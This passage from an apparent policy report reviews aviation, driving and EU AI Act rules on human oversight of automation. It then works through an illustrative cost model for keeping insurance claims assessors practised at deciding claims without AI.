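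*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), is also voluntary. The European airline policies it describes range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand-flying on passenger flights. It advises airlines to set conditions for hand-flying that take account of weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience.

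*Pilots* (2022), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires airlines to give pilots simulator training in manual control during slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and instrument departures and arrivals. The training must also cover recovery from upsets and bounced landings. The Air France 447 copilots had never practised the lost-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so the rule addresses a real gap. However, requiring this training does not measure whether pilots' skills have declined.

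For cars, UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop steering but must be available to resume. The system must monitor whether the driver is available. When it asks the driver to take over, it keeps driving and strengthens the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting to stop the car, except in an emergency such as a severe failure.

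Ten seconds matches the time judged adequate for a distracted driver in one of the reviews of takeover studies. The regulation gives the driver this time and provides a safe stop as a fallback, so safety does not depend entirely on a fast takeover. But it does not require anyone to check whether drivers who use the system for years still drive well without it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

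Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they postponed them to 2 August 2028. Article 14 protects noticing, understanding and authority. But a hospital could satisfy it with staff who can recognise a bad result and stop the system, even if they could no longer do the work themselves.

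Neither the AI Act nor Regulation 157 requires anyone to measure unaided performance. Airline proficiency checks come closest to measuring it. US checks include an instrument approach flown by hand with one engine failed, so an examiner judges some manual flying. But the checks are pass or fail against a fixed standard, so a pilot could get steadily worse for years before failing. The examiner also learns little about how well the pilot navigates without the flight computer.

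EASA recommends the more informative approach of using recorded flight data to track how far aircraft stray from their usual precision as airlines adjust their policies on manual flying. An airline that compared the same pilots' hand-flown approaches over time could detect a gradual decline. Other employers could track the work they reserve for practice in much the same way.

### A worked example

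Suppose ten assessors at an insurance company use AI to settle claims. During an outage, ordinary claims can wait but urgent ones cannot. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Total staff time | 350 hours a week |
| Claims | 2,000 a week, of which 600 are urgent |
| Staff time per claim with AI | 6 minutes |
| Unaided time per claim, in practice | 30 minutes |
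| Unaided time per claim, out of practice | 45 minutes |
| Wrong decisions by AI | 3% |
| Wrong decisions by a practised assessor alone | 6% |
| Cost of staff time | $40 an hour |
| Cost of leaving an urgent claim unsettled for a week | $2,000 |

The company starts with what the team must be able to do. In a week without AI, the team has 350 hours for 600 urgent claims, or 35 minutes per claim. A practised team can work at that pace. A team that needs 45 minutes per claim would settle only 467, and the 133 unsettled claims would cost $266,000.

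The company starts by giving its assessors 5% of claims to decide themselves, or 100 a week, which is ten for each assessor. The 5% is a guess, because the company has no measured rate for how much practice assessors need, and the formula for holding skill steady gives very different answers depending on how people learn. A computer picks the claims at random so that nobody can choose the easy ones, and it hides the AI's answer until the assessor has recorded a decision. If the two disagree, a second assessor settles the claim.

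**Cost of the lost output.** Each reserved claim takes 24 minutes longer than it would with AI, which adds 40 hours a week. If the assessors' errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree on about nine claims in 100, and settling those takes another 4.5 hours, for a total of 44.5 hours a week, or $92,560 a year. Few extra errors should reach customers, because the second assessor looks at every disagreement.

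Twice a year, a manager also switches off the AI for half a day without warning. The team has to notice the outage, find the records and pick out the urgent claims. It settles 70 claims by hand, which takes 28 hours longer than with AI and costs an extra $1,120. Including both drills, the programme costs $94,800 a year.

If practice prevents the $266,000 loss, the programme pays for itself when the company expects a week-long outage at least once every 2.8 years. If it expects one every ten years, the average loss is $26,600 a year, and it should look for a cheaper fallback, such as former assessors who agree to be on call, though they would need some practice too.

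**Scheduling the tests.** The reserved claims serve as the regular test. The company uses the first three months as a baseline, ideally before the assessors have used the AI for long, then reviews the results every three months. Each review covers 1,300 claims. At an error rate of 6%, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points for the team and 4 points for one assessor. The company can therefore judge the team's error rate each quarter, but it should not judge an individual on a single quarter's errors.

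**Setting the result that would change the split.** The company writes down its rules before it sees any results. If the average unaided time rises above 33 minutes, or the error rate above 8%, it doubles the share to 10%. The 33-minute limit is slightly below the 35 minutes that an outage allows. A two-point rise in the error rate is about the smallest the company could distinguish from chance by comparing two quarters. If six months at 10% does not bring the results back within the limits, the company stops relying on practice and pays for another fallback.

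The drills can reveal problems that more practice on claims will not fix. Assessors may work quickly on reserved claims but take two hours to realise that the AI has failed, in which case the company needs a better alarm. If they cannot open the customer records without the AI, the company needs a separate copy of the records.

If all the results stay within the limits for a year, the company picks five assessors at random and halves their share to 2.5%. It then compares how much each group's times and errors change from its earlier results. Five people per group is too few to detect a small difference, but a large one would show that the company had cut too far. If the groups still look alike after another year, the company can halve everyone's share, saving about $46,000 a year, and keep testing.
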